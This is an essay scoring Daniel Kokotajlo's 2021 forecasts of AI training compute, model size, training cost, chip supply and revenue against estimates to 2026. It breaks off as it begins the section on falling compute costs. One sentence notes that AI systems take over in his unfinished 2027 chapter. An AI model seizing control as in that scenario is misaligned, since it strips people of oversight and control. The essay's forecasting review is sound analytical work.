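# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts of AI training runs and investment, checked against the record to 2026

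## What Kokotajlo forecast in 2021, and how he reached his figures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted a story about the near future of artificial intelligence on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The story, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), has a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. Much of it concerns chatbots, propaganda and politics, but he also forecast how large AI models would become, how much computation and money their training would take, whether they would earn that money back, and how chip supply and public excitement would change. OpenAI hired him in 2022; he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

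He wrote the piece, called "the vignette" here, for a workshop on vignettes, which are short, concrete stories of how the future might go. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on top of it, and carried on. He argued that most stories about the future start from an ending and work backwards, and that most serious discussion is too abstract to include dates. Sometimes he found a step implausible but kept it because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, and he invited anyone who later criticized him for that to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021.

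The vignette is hard to score because it gives no probabilities and each year depends on the one before, so an early miss undermines the premise of later claims. Clara Collier interviewed Kokotajlo about the results in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), and he told her that he had never been confident of every item. The lull he wrote into 2024 should not be read as scepticism about AI. In a later note he put his 2021 median for advanced AI at around 2029, and AI systems take over in his unfinished chapter on 2027.

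### GPT-3 and the basic terms

Kokotajlo's point of comparison was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. According to TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*, GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion, and the previous record-holder, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, has 17 billion.

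A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the number of FLOP in a model's final training run, excluding experiments and failed runs. The cloud company Lambda Labs estimated GPT-3's training compute at 3.114×10^23 FLOP. TechTalks reported this estimate and a cost of $4.6 million at rental prices.

Developers measure training text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters on every token. Training a dense model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so GPT-3's parameter count and training compute imply about 300 billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it can be much larger for the same compute. Both kinds first go through pre-training, where they learn to predict large amounts of data. Post-training, usually called fine-tuning in 2021, then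 trains them on chosen tasks and feedback.

Cost is the most ambiguous of these quantities. Amortised cost counts only the share of the hardware's value that one training run uses up, usually with energy added. Acquisition cost is the full price of buying that hardware, and can be many times higher. Kokotajlo did not specify which he meant. He also gave no figure for capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

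### The claims, year by year

*What 2026 looks like* contains the following claims about training, money, chips and hype. Fabs are chip factories, and distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

| Year | Models and training | Revenue and investment | Chips | Hype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Models "similar in size to GPT-3", but with images, video and better data | People pay for chatbots because they are fun; the chatbot market grows faster than 30% a year | No claim | "Building" |
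| 2023 | The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a whole year to train; going bigger looks hard | Revenue covers training costs "within a year or so"; venture capital floods into startups, though most of their apps don't work yet | Training takes "a significant fraction" of the output of Nvidia and others | "Insane" |
| 2024 | Nothing substantially bigger; the largest run uses about 5×10^25 FLOP; companies spend on fine-tuning and distilling | Some of the apps start working; growth in chatbot users slows; any effect on GDP is too small to detect | The shortage starts to ease as new fabs open; US–China export controls and tariffs do little to slow hardware; AI helps a little with chip design | Begins to fade |
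| 2025 | Models already have "trillions of parameters"; attention moves to running them for longer; pre-training needs a tenth of the compute it needed in 2020 | No claim | Compute for training costs a tenth of its 2020 price | No claim |
| 2026 | Bigger models, trained for longer; no figures | Assistants provide lucrative services; startups multiply; the stock market is "going crazy"; world GDP growth has not accelerated | A new shortage; capital pours into fabs, which take time to build | Grows again |

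The 2022 entry on the chatbot market comes from an edit that Kokotajlo made the day after posting, when he learned that the market already existed. He cited a market of $420 million a year in China and about $2 billion worldwide, with the world market projected to grow about 30% a year. At that rate it would reach about $7.4 billion in 2026, so he was in effect forecasting a larger market than that.

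The chip claims are much vaguer. Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that they were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly, though he thought he had overestimated how fast new fabs would arrive.

His only figure for training compute was an afterthought too. Rohin Shah, who summarised AI safety research in a regular newsletter, had described the post as qualitative. In comments of 7 August 2021 Kokotajlo explained that he had added training compute in response. The figure, 5×10^25 FLOP, is about 160 times GPT-3's. The half-trillion-parameter model is only about three times GPT-3's size. Nearly all the rest of the increase has to come from more training data: by the six-FLOP rule, about 17 trillion tokens, or more than fifty times what GPT-3 saw. (Images and video complicate the count, and a developer can also reuse data.)

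### Cotra's trends, with adjustments

Kokotajlo relied on Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for prices and spending. In 2020 Cotra had forecast when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. She estimated how much training compute this would take with 2020 algorithms, then projected three trends: the price of compute, algorithmic progress (how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls) and willingness to spend on a single run. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the trends, which are the part Kokotajlo borrowed.

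Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* has the price of compute halving every 2.5 years, the compute requirement halving every 2 to 3.5 years, and the most expensive training run of 2025 costing $1 billion. Kokotajlo thought he was projecting that compute prices would fall and algorithms would improve about 50% faster than in her figures in the near term, and that willingness to spend would be "a bit less" than in hers.

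For 2025, Kokotajlo forecast a tenfold gain on each of the two technical trends, or a hundredfold gain combined, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 would cost ten million. Cotra's own rates give a combined gain of only 11 to 23 times over five years. Kokotajlo's adjustment, which speeds up both trends by half, gives 35 to 108 times, so his hundredfold gain is a generous rounding near the top of that range.

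Algorithmic progress was the least secure of these inputs, and Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on it. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a broader, vaguer goal to be harder. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributed most of her forecast's error to this estimate, because progress was far faster than she had assumed. Kokotajlo had at least adjusted the estimate toward faster progress.

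His compute and cost figures for the largest run are consistent with each other. Cotra forecast in 2020 that a dollar would buy about 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025. Following her trend back to 2023 gives a cost of roughly $220 million for 5×10^25 FLOP. Kokotajlo's faster fall in prices gives about $145 million. Either figure roughly fits the low end of "hundreds of millions".

The claim about chip output fits less well. If the run lasted a year and the chips worked at a third of their peak speed, it would need around 16,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the leading data-centre chip of 2021. Nvidia was already selling several billion dollars' worth of data-centre hardware a year, so that order would have been a few percent of its sales. It would be "a significant fraction" only if the run were larger or several companies were training at once. Kokotajlo wrote of models in the plural, so he may have meant the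 latter.

Kokotajlo's spending figure of "hundreds of millions" of dollars was bold for 2021, though below Cotra's trend. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) gave a median of $35 million for the compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar found that the superforecasters' figure was already too low in 2023.

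The revenue claim has a different origin. In a footnote, Kokotajlo cited an estimate by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, that GPT-3 was earning $120 million a year, about 20 times its training cost. That implies a training cost of $6 million, close to Lambda's figure. Given this estimate, a forecast that revenue would cover training costs in about a year looks cautious. If training costs rose to, say, $300 million, annual revenue would have to grow only two and a half times in two years to match them, and it could fall from 20 times the training cost to an equal amount. The comparison leaves out the expense of running the models for customers, so a developer could earn as much as it spent on training and still lose money.

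### The dispute over half a trillion parameters

Readers objected to the model size almost at once. Two commenters, Avturchin and SoerenMind, thought half a trillion parameters was too small a step from GPT-3, and the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested about 10 trillion. Recent growth supported their view, since GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, while Kokotajlo forecast a threefold increase by 2023.

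He replied that developers would train their models for longer and on better data instead, partly to keep running costs down. The computation a dense model needs to produce each token is proportional to its size, so a model with 10 trillion parameters costs about twenty times as much to run as one with half a trillion. After paying once for training, developers keep paying to run the model for as long as customers use it.

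Kokotajlo and Hendrycks differed less on compute than on model size. A dense 10-trillion-parameter model trained on only GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would need about 1.8×10^25 FLOP, which is less than Kokotajlo's figure for the record run, so Hendrycks's number did not require a bigger budget. The two sides disagreed about how a developer would divide the budget between parameters and data.

A harder problem for Kokotajlo is that the model sizes in his vignette are difficult to reconcile. The biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, and in 2024 "we don't see anything substantially bigger". Yet the 2025 entry describes models as "trillions of parameters big already", in a passage about how nobody cares about size any more. Even two trillion would be four times the 2023 figure, and the word "already" suggests that the growth was over by then.

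The entries would be compatible if the half-trillion ceiling applied only to dense models and the trillions of 2025 included mixture-of-experts models. A footnote gives this reading some support, since in it Kokotajlo counted only dense parameters. But Google had published a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, so "trillions" in 2025 would hardly be a forecast. The 2025 entry also does not indicate that he had changed what he was counting. When Collier asked him about the vignette in 2026, he said the "trillions of parameters" came from extrapolating the growth in model size after reading work like Cotra's, and did not mention mixture-of-experts models.

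So the footnote makes the figures consistent, but it doesn't show that he meant them that way. It seems more likely that he had a growth trend in mind for one chapter and a pause for another, and never reconciled them. It is fairest to check the figures separately, treating half a trillion as a claim about dense models in 2023 and 2024, and "trillions" as a looser claim about 2025.

### Reception

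In an exchange with Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter assessing how much credit the vignette deserved, Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI had thought it "about right". He described the vignette as an attempt to project fairly ordinary trends in AI capabilities and their effects on society.

The post became more widely known in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors. Scott Alexander (2025) opened *Introducing AI 2027* with the 2021 post and wrote, "He got it all right." He qualified this in the next paragraph. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as forecast; AI reached human level at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than forecast; the predicted wave of AI propaganda had not arrived; and the period from mid-2025 onwards was still to come. He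 still thought that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. Alexander, who was by then a volunteer on *AI 2027*, did not discuss the figures for parameters, FLOP or dollars.

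## 2022 to 2024: model size, compute and cost in the GPT-4 era

Kokotajlo forecast that in 2022 OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind would all have multimodal models about as large as GPT-3. Their public models, at least, fell a little short of this. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists one model of exactly GPT-3's size from May 2022, Meta's OPT-175B, but it handled only text. Around the end of that year, Kokotajlo conceded in a comment under *What 2026 looks like* that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those publicly available.

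*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, seven months before its release. Most of Kokotajlo's claims for 2023 and 2024 have to be checked against GPT-4 and the models that followed it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so much of the evidence comes from leaks and outside estimates.

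### Training compute

Kokotajlo forecast that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has estimates for most of the big models of the period.

| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the forecast | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 42% | Reported chips and training time |
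| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 100% | Benchmark scores and some hardware details |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 76% | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 76% | Parameters and training data |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0×10^25 | 60% | Chips, training time and company statements |

The exact match with Gemini Ultra is partly luck, because some of these estimates are rough. The best ones come from counting operations, which the six-FLOP rule makes possible when a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a second method for when only the hardware is known. This method multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the chips' peak speed, then by the share of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30% to 50%.

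The estimate for GPT-4 is of this second kind. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that OpenAI used about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Running at peak speed for that long, the chips would have done about 5×10^25 FLOP. For Patel and Nishball's figure of 2.15×10^25 FLOP to be right, the chips must have run at 40% to 44% of peak, which is plausible.

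When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute among models whose compute it knows, uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated 2.6×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8×10^25, and more than four times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2.

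Epoch's stated error ranges are wider still. Its 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones, and it gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, the speculative range puts GPT-4's training compute between 7×10^23 and 6.5×10^26 FLOP, though a value near either end would contradict the reported chip count. The firmest comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, where the forecast was about 30% too high.

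Kokotajlo also forecast that no substantially bigger model would appear in 2024, which went against the trend. In April 2024 Rahman and colleagues calculated that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP before the year was out. No model released that year has a compute estimate near that. In June Patel and Nishball wrote that every model since GPT-4 had used roughly the same compute, and that OpenAI had put most of its extra capacity into smaller models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. This is close to what Kokotajlo described, but for a different reason. He expected companies to prefer fine-tuning and distilling the models they had, whereas the real companies were racing to build clusters of 100,000 chips so that they could train something larger.

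Some of those larger runs were under way before 2024 ended. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5, which came out in 2025, between May and September 2024, and estimates its compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, only 1.3 times the forecast. Grok-3, also released in early 2025, exceeds the forecast by much more, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, and a run of that size must have started in 2024. It's unclear from Kokotajlo's wording whether these runs count. "We don't see anything substantially bigger" suggests released models, but his figure is for compute "spent on a single training run". He was right about 2024 if only models released by then count, but his figure was already too low by the end of the year if runs in progress count too. When Collier suggested that companies had trained some bigger models in 2024, Kokotajlo agreed.

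### Model size

Kokotajlo forecast that the biggest models of 2023 would have half a trillion parameters. Google had already passed that in 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) lists PaLM as a dense model. The largest dense models on Epoch's 2024 list are smaller, at 405 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 and 340 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron-4. So dense models did stop growing at about the size he named. They stopped because they were expensive to run, which is much the same reason he gave when commenters challenged him.

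Patel and Wong attribute the problem to the need to read every parameter of a dense model from memory for each token it produces. They calculated that a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's best chip at the time, could not run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens a second, about the pace of a very fast reader. They put the practical limit for such a server at around 300 billion parameters. Training costs were also an obstacle to larger dense models. In January 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that a dense model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train, and one with 10 trillion, the size Hendrycks had suggested to Kokotajlo, about $30 billion. The cost rises a hundredfold for a tenfold increase in size because SemiAnalysis assumed that the training data would grow in proportion.

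Llama 3.1 405B is the closest match to the model Kokotajlo had in mind. Rearranging the six-FLOP rule gives the number of tokens:

tokens ≈ training compute ÷ (6 × parameters)

- Kokotajlo's model: 5×10^25 ÷ (6 × 5×10^11) ≈ 17 trillion tokens
- Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8×10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.05×10^11) ≈ 15.6 trillion tokens

The resemblance is close, but Kokotajlo never forecast a token count. The 17 trillion figure assumes that his size and compute figures describe the same model. Llama was released in July 2024, a year later than he forecast for a model of this size, and it handled only text, whereas his models were multimodal.

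GPT-4 did appear in 2023, but it seems to have had a different design. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised details leaked from a SemiAnalysis report. According to the leak, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters. It has 16 "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token, and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens.

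These figures are at least consistent with the compute estimate. Two experts together have 222 billion parameters, and training that many on 13 trillion tokens takes 1.7×10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 2.1×10^25 implies about 270 billion active parameters, and the parts of the network that all tokens share could account for the difference. GPT-4 therefore had more than three times the forecast number of parameters in total, but used a little over half the forecast number on each token. The forecast is wrong by either measure, unless it covers only dense models, which would exclude GPT-4.

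Kokotajlo was more accurate on the underlying point he argued with Hendrycks, that developers would spend their compute on data more than on model size. Training compute rose about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the leaked figures are right, the number of parameters used per token rose only about 1.5-fold while the number of training tokens rose about 43-fold, so nearly all the growth went into data. By April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying something similar in public. Fortune (2023) reported that he said at an MIT event that the era of "these giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways".

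### What a training run cost

Whether the biggest models of 2023 cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" depends on what counts as cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost in three ways.

Their preferred method is amortised cost. They start with the price of the chips, servers and networking, reduce it for the hardware's age at the start of training, and charge the run for the value the hardware loses during the run. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear.

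The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy. By the spring of 2022 it had lost about 43% of its value and was worth around $455 million. The 95-day training run used up a little over 8% of that remaining value, or about $38 million, and electricity brings the total cost of the run to about $40 million.

The second method multiplies the chip hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. Its figures are about twice as high on average, since the rental price includes the cloud company's profit. The third method covers the model's whole development. It starts from the amortised cost and adds the cost of experiments, failed runs and fine-tuning, and the pay of the researchers and engineers. Together, the final run and this additional computing use between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run alone. For GPT-4, the hardware part comes to $90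 million. Hardware was 47% to 64% of the total across the four models studied this way, so GPT-4's whole development would have cost roughly $140 million to $190 million.

| What the figure includes | GPT-4 | "Hundreds of millions"? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value used up in the final run, plus energy | $40 million | No |
| The final run at cloud rental prices | $78 million | No |
| Hardware value used up over the whole development | $90 million | No |
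| The same, plus energy and staff | About $140–190 million | Nearly |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million | Yes |

The cloud-price figure in the table is from Stanford's AI Index for 2024, quoted in ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured* (2024). According to Fortune (2024), Altman put GPT-4's cost at "more than" $100 million but did not make clear what he was counting. That figure is a little above the cloud price and well below the purchase price. All of these estimates are approximate. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, Cottier and colleagues give their amortised figures a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central value, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

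Cloud prices are probably the fairest test of the forecast. Kokotajlo was thinking about how much compute a dollar would buy for a single run, so the comparison should exclude staff costs and the full price of a cluster that OpenAI could keep using. Measured at cloud prices, GPT-4 falls short of the forecast, but Gemini Ultra and Meta's flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, come close. The AI Index estimated the cost of Gemini Ultra at $191 million and later that of Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Kokotajlo's compute forecast and price assumptions together imply a cost of $145 million to $220 million, so Gemini Ultra matched his forecast on compute, cost and year.

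The run cost Google far less than $191 million, because Google designs its own chips. Cottier and colleagues assumed that these cost it around $5,000 each and put the run's amortised cost at $30 million. By 2024, Anthropic had also trained a model of this scale for less. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as Llama's. "Hundreds of millions" was about right for the most expensive runs at market prices, but it was a high estimate of what they cost the developers.

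### Training time and chip supply

Kokotajlo's forecast that the biggest models would take a whole year to train was wrong. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and the median was 33 days among the models for which Cottier and colleagues had training times. Patel and Wong suggest that developers avoid very long runs because they need results soon enough to learn from them and change the design.

The number of chips was much closer to what Kokotajlo's forecast implied. His run would have needed around 12,000 A100s for a year at the speed GPT-4's chips reached, or 16,000 at a third of peak speed. OpenAI used about 20,000 for three months. GPT-4 had less than half the compute he forecast mainly because its run was shorter.

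He also wrote that training would take a significant fraction of the output of Nvidia and other chipmakers. This is hard to defend for GPT-4 alone. Nvidia's data-centre sales were above $10 billion a year by 2022, so GPT-4's $800 million of hardware would have been less than 8% of those sales even if it had all come from Nvidia in a single year. If he meant all the large developers together, the claim is too vague to check.

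### Revenue against training cost

In the 2023 chapter, Kokotajlo forecast that revenue would be high enough to recoup training costs "within a year or so". If that means the cost of training one model, he was right by a wide margin. In her interview with him, Collier gave OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2023 as more than $2 billion. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the company earned less than that in all of 2023. But one month at that rate is about $170 million, twice what GPT-4's final run would have cost at cloud prices. A year at that rate would have paid for the entire cluster more than twice over.

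The answer changes if training costs include everything OpenAI spent on developing models. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute and, on Epoch's reading of the accounts, another $2 billion on research compute. It spent a further $1.8 billion running the models for customers. Revenue was around $3.7 billion, so after paying to run its models, OpenAI had about $1.9 billion left to cover $5 billion of research and training compute, not counting salaries.

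Both results can be true because the final training run of a released model is only a small part of what a developer spends, and each new round of models costs more than the last. A company can earn back the cost of last year's model several times over and still lose money because of what it spends on next year's. Kokotajlo's sentence reads most naturally as a claim about the models he had just described, not about company profits, so it should count as correct even though OpenAI lost money in 2024.

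### A LessWrong user's grading

In February 2025 a LessWrong user graded every claim in the chapters for 2022 to 2024 that could be read as a prediction, including those on propaganda and politics. The user scored each claim 0 if clearly wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if clearly right, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. They spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. The forecaster Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, commented on the scores but did not check them all.

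The published totals for the 35 claims are 19 right, 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which add up to only 33. The rows for the separate years add up to 19, 9 and 7, with an average score of 1.34 rather than the published 1.43. The grader changed several scores after the first draft, so the table and the average may come from different versions. Either way, slightly more than half the claims were right.

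The grader multiplied correctness by difficulty to pick the three most impressive claims: that revenue would cover training costs, that 2024 would bring nothing substantially bigger, and that the largest run would use about 5×10^25 FLOP. The grader did not pick the claim that the biggest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. As evidence for the compute figure, the grader cited a model called V3, presumably DeepSeek's, at 3.5×10^24 FLOP. A commenter objected that this was less than a tenth of the forecast and suggested Grok-2 instead. The commenter was right, though Llama 3.1 405B would have been better evidence than Grok-2.

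The choice of highlights is more doubtful. Kokotajlo derived the compute figure from his claim that nothing bigger would appear, so the grader partly rewarded the same forecast twice. The revenue claim was cautious, given how much he believed GPT-3 was already earning.

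## 2025 and 2026: larger training runs, smaller flagship models and cheaper compute

In his chapter for 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore" and that developers cared more about letting models run longer before they answered. The largest actual training runs kept growing. xAI followed Grok-3 with Grok 4, whose training run Epoch AI lists as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the largest run he had expected by 2024. But most of the best models of 2025 were much smaller than Grok 4, and they improved mainly because developers trained them to reason at length.

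### Training models to run longer

In the vignette, models run longer by working in "bureaucracies". Kokotajlo told Collier that he meant roughly what people now call agent frameworks, in which several AI agents call on one another and check one another's work. He also had a simpler idea, now called chain of thought, that a model could write notes to itself as it worked. In his chapter on 2024, these notes work much less well than developers had hoped, because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish.

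Chain of thought succeeded slightly earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Kokotajlo had expected developers to use games for this training, but, as he told Collier, they used maths, coding and web-research problems instead.

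Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 give some idea of how much this training mattered. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pre-training loss and by their scores on the AECI, the company's internal index of ability across many benchmarks. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training, and a lower loss is better. The OpenAI figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post.

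| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, so nearly all of the 22-point gap between them must have come from what OpenAI did after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four and still scored 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

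Running models for longer costs money each time somebody uses them. Companies may have been able to afford this because the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Kokotajlo was therefore right about where the gains of 2025 would come from, but less accurate about the method. He had put more weight on combining several models, whereas the main advance was training a single model to produce longer chains of reasoning.

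### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a company choosing a smaller training run for its flagship. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the choice with an illustrative budget. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so a model like GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Epoch estimated that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, which would cut the pre-training budget to $20 million and leave post-training at $2 million.

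Post-training was also cheaper to expand. Epoch judged that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. In the example, tripling post-training adds $4 million to the cost, compared with $400 million for pre-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the computing capacity for experiments, and that competition from Anthropic's coding models gave it reason not to wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of chips. Epoch's Josh You told the publication that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers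 and experiments.

OpenAI was typical in this. Epoch found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6.3×10^25 FLOP. That limit is not far above Kokotajlo's figure for 2024. The bigger exceptions showed little benefit from their size. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat the best models from rival companies, and Transformer reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

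Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely. One Epoch figure is 6.4×10^25 FLOP. But in the article on GPT-5, Epoch put the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5's to be only slightly lower. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that would buy well over 10^26 FLOP, and even the $200 million in the illustration would buy 2×10^26. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 under either estimate, but the size of the drop depends on which is right.

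Epoch expected the pause in pre-training to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, the $2 million in the example would grow to $2 billion within a year, so post-training would soon stop being the cheaper option. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Pre-training started to improve quickly again. According to 机器之心, the loss of Anthropic's best released models fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. The evaluation group METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before.

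Anthropic's Kaplan attributed this to algorithmic progress rather than to much larger training runs, whereas the vignette's chapter for 2026 has "bigger models" that are "trained for longer". His post disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including models that set new records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. The total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, which cited a clarification on Twitter.

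Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than twice the compute that Kokotajlo forecast for the largest training run of 2024. Few readers would have believed a forecast that leading models would stay near that scale for two more years.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and the exceptions may be the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size and compute of leading models, pointed out in backslashN's thread that the statement is compatible with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, and probably for Opus 5.5. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also says Anthropic likely scaled up training compute for Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model.

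Earlier outside estimates had put Mythos 5 at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, more than twice Grok 4's figure. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered his estimates, and he now uses 3×10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0. He guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, but the company has delayed its pre-training until January 2027. If Nesov is right, You's expectation that nobody would complete a 10^27 FLOP run before 2027 will have held for Anthropic. These are all estimates, and Anthropic has not published a figure for any single model.

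Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is a useful check on the vignette's "trillions of parameters". He suggests about 450 billion parameters in use on each token, 60 training tokens for each of those parameters, and eight times as many parameters in total as in use. That gives 27 trillion tokens and, by the six-FLOP rule, a training compute of

6 × (4.5×10^11) × (2.7×10^13) ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP,

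which fits under Anthropic's ceiling. The total size would be about 3.6 trillion parameters. "Trillions" was probably right, then, although GPT-4 had apparently come close to two trillion by 2023.

Counting only the final run also leaves out some of the compute behind a model. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used for the larger. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was trained partly on data from Mythos 5. If so, the low figure for Opus 4.8 omits the large amount of compute used for Mythos 5.

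Anthropic had a regulatory reason to publish these numbers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for their rules on frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that this threshold can miss highly capable models and that regulators should lower it to 10^25 FLOP. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data. Other companies' 2026 models may therefore have used considerably more compute than Claude.

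### The hundredfold fall in cost

Kokotajlo forecast that a training run costing $1 billion in 2020 would cost $10 million in 2025, because algorithms would become ten times more efficient and the price of compute would fall tenfold.

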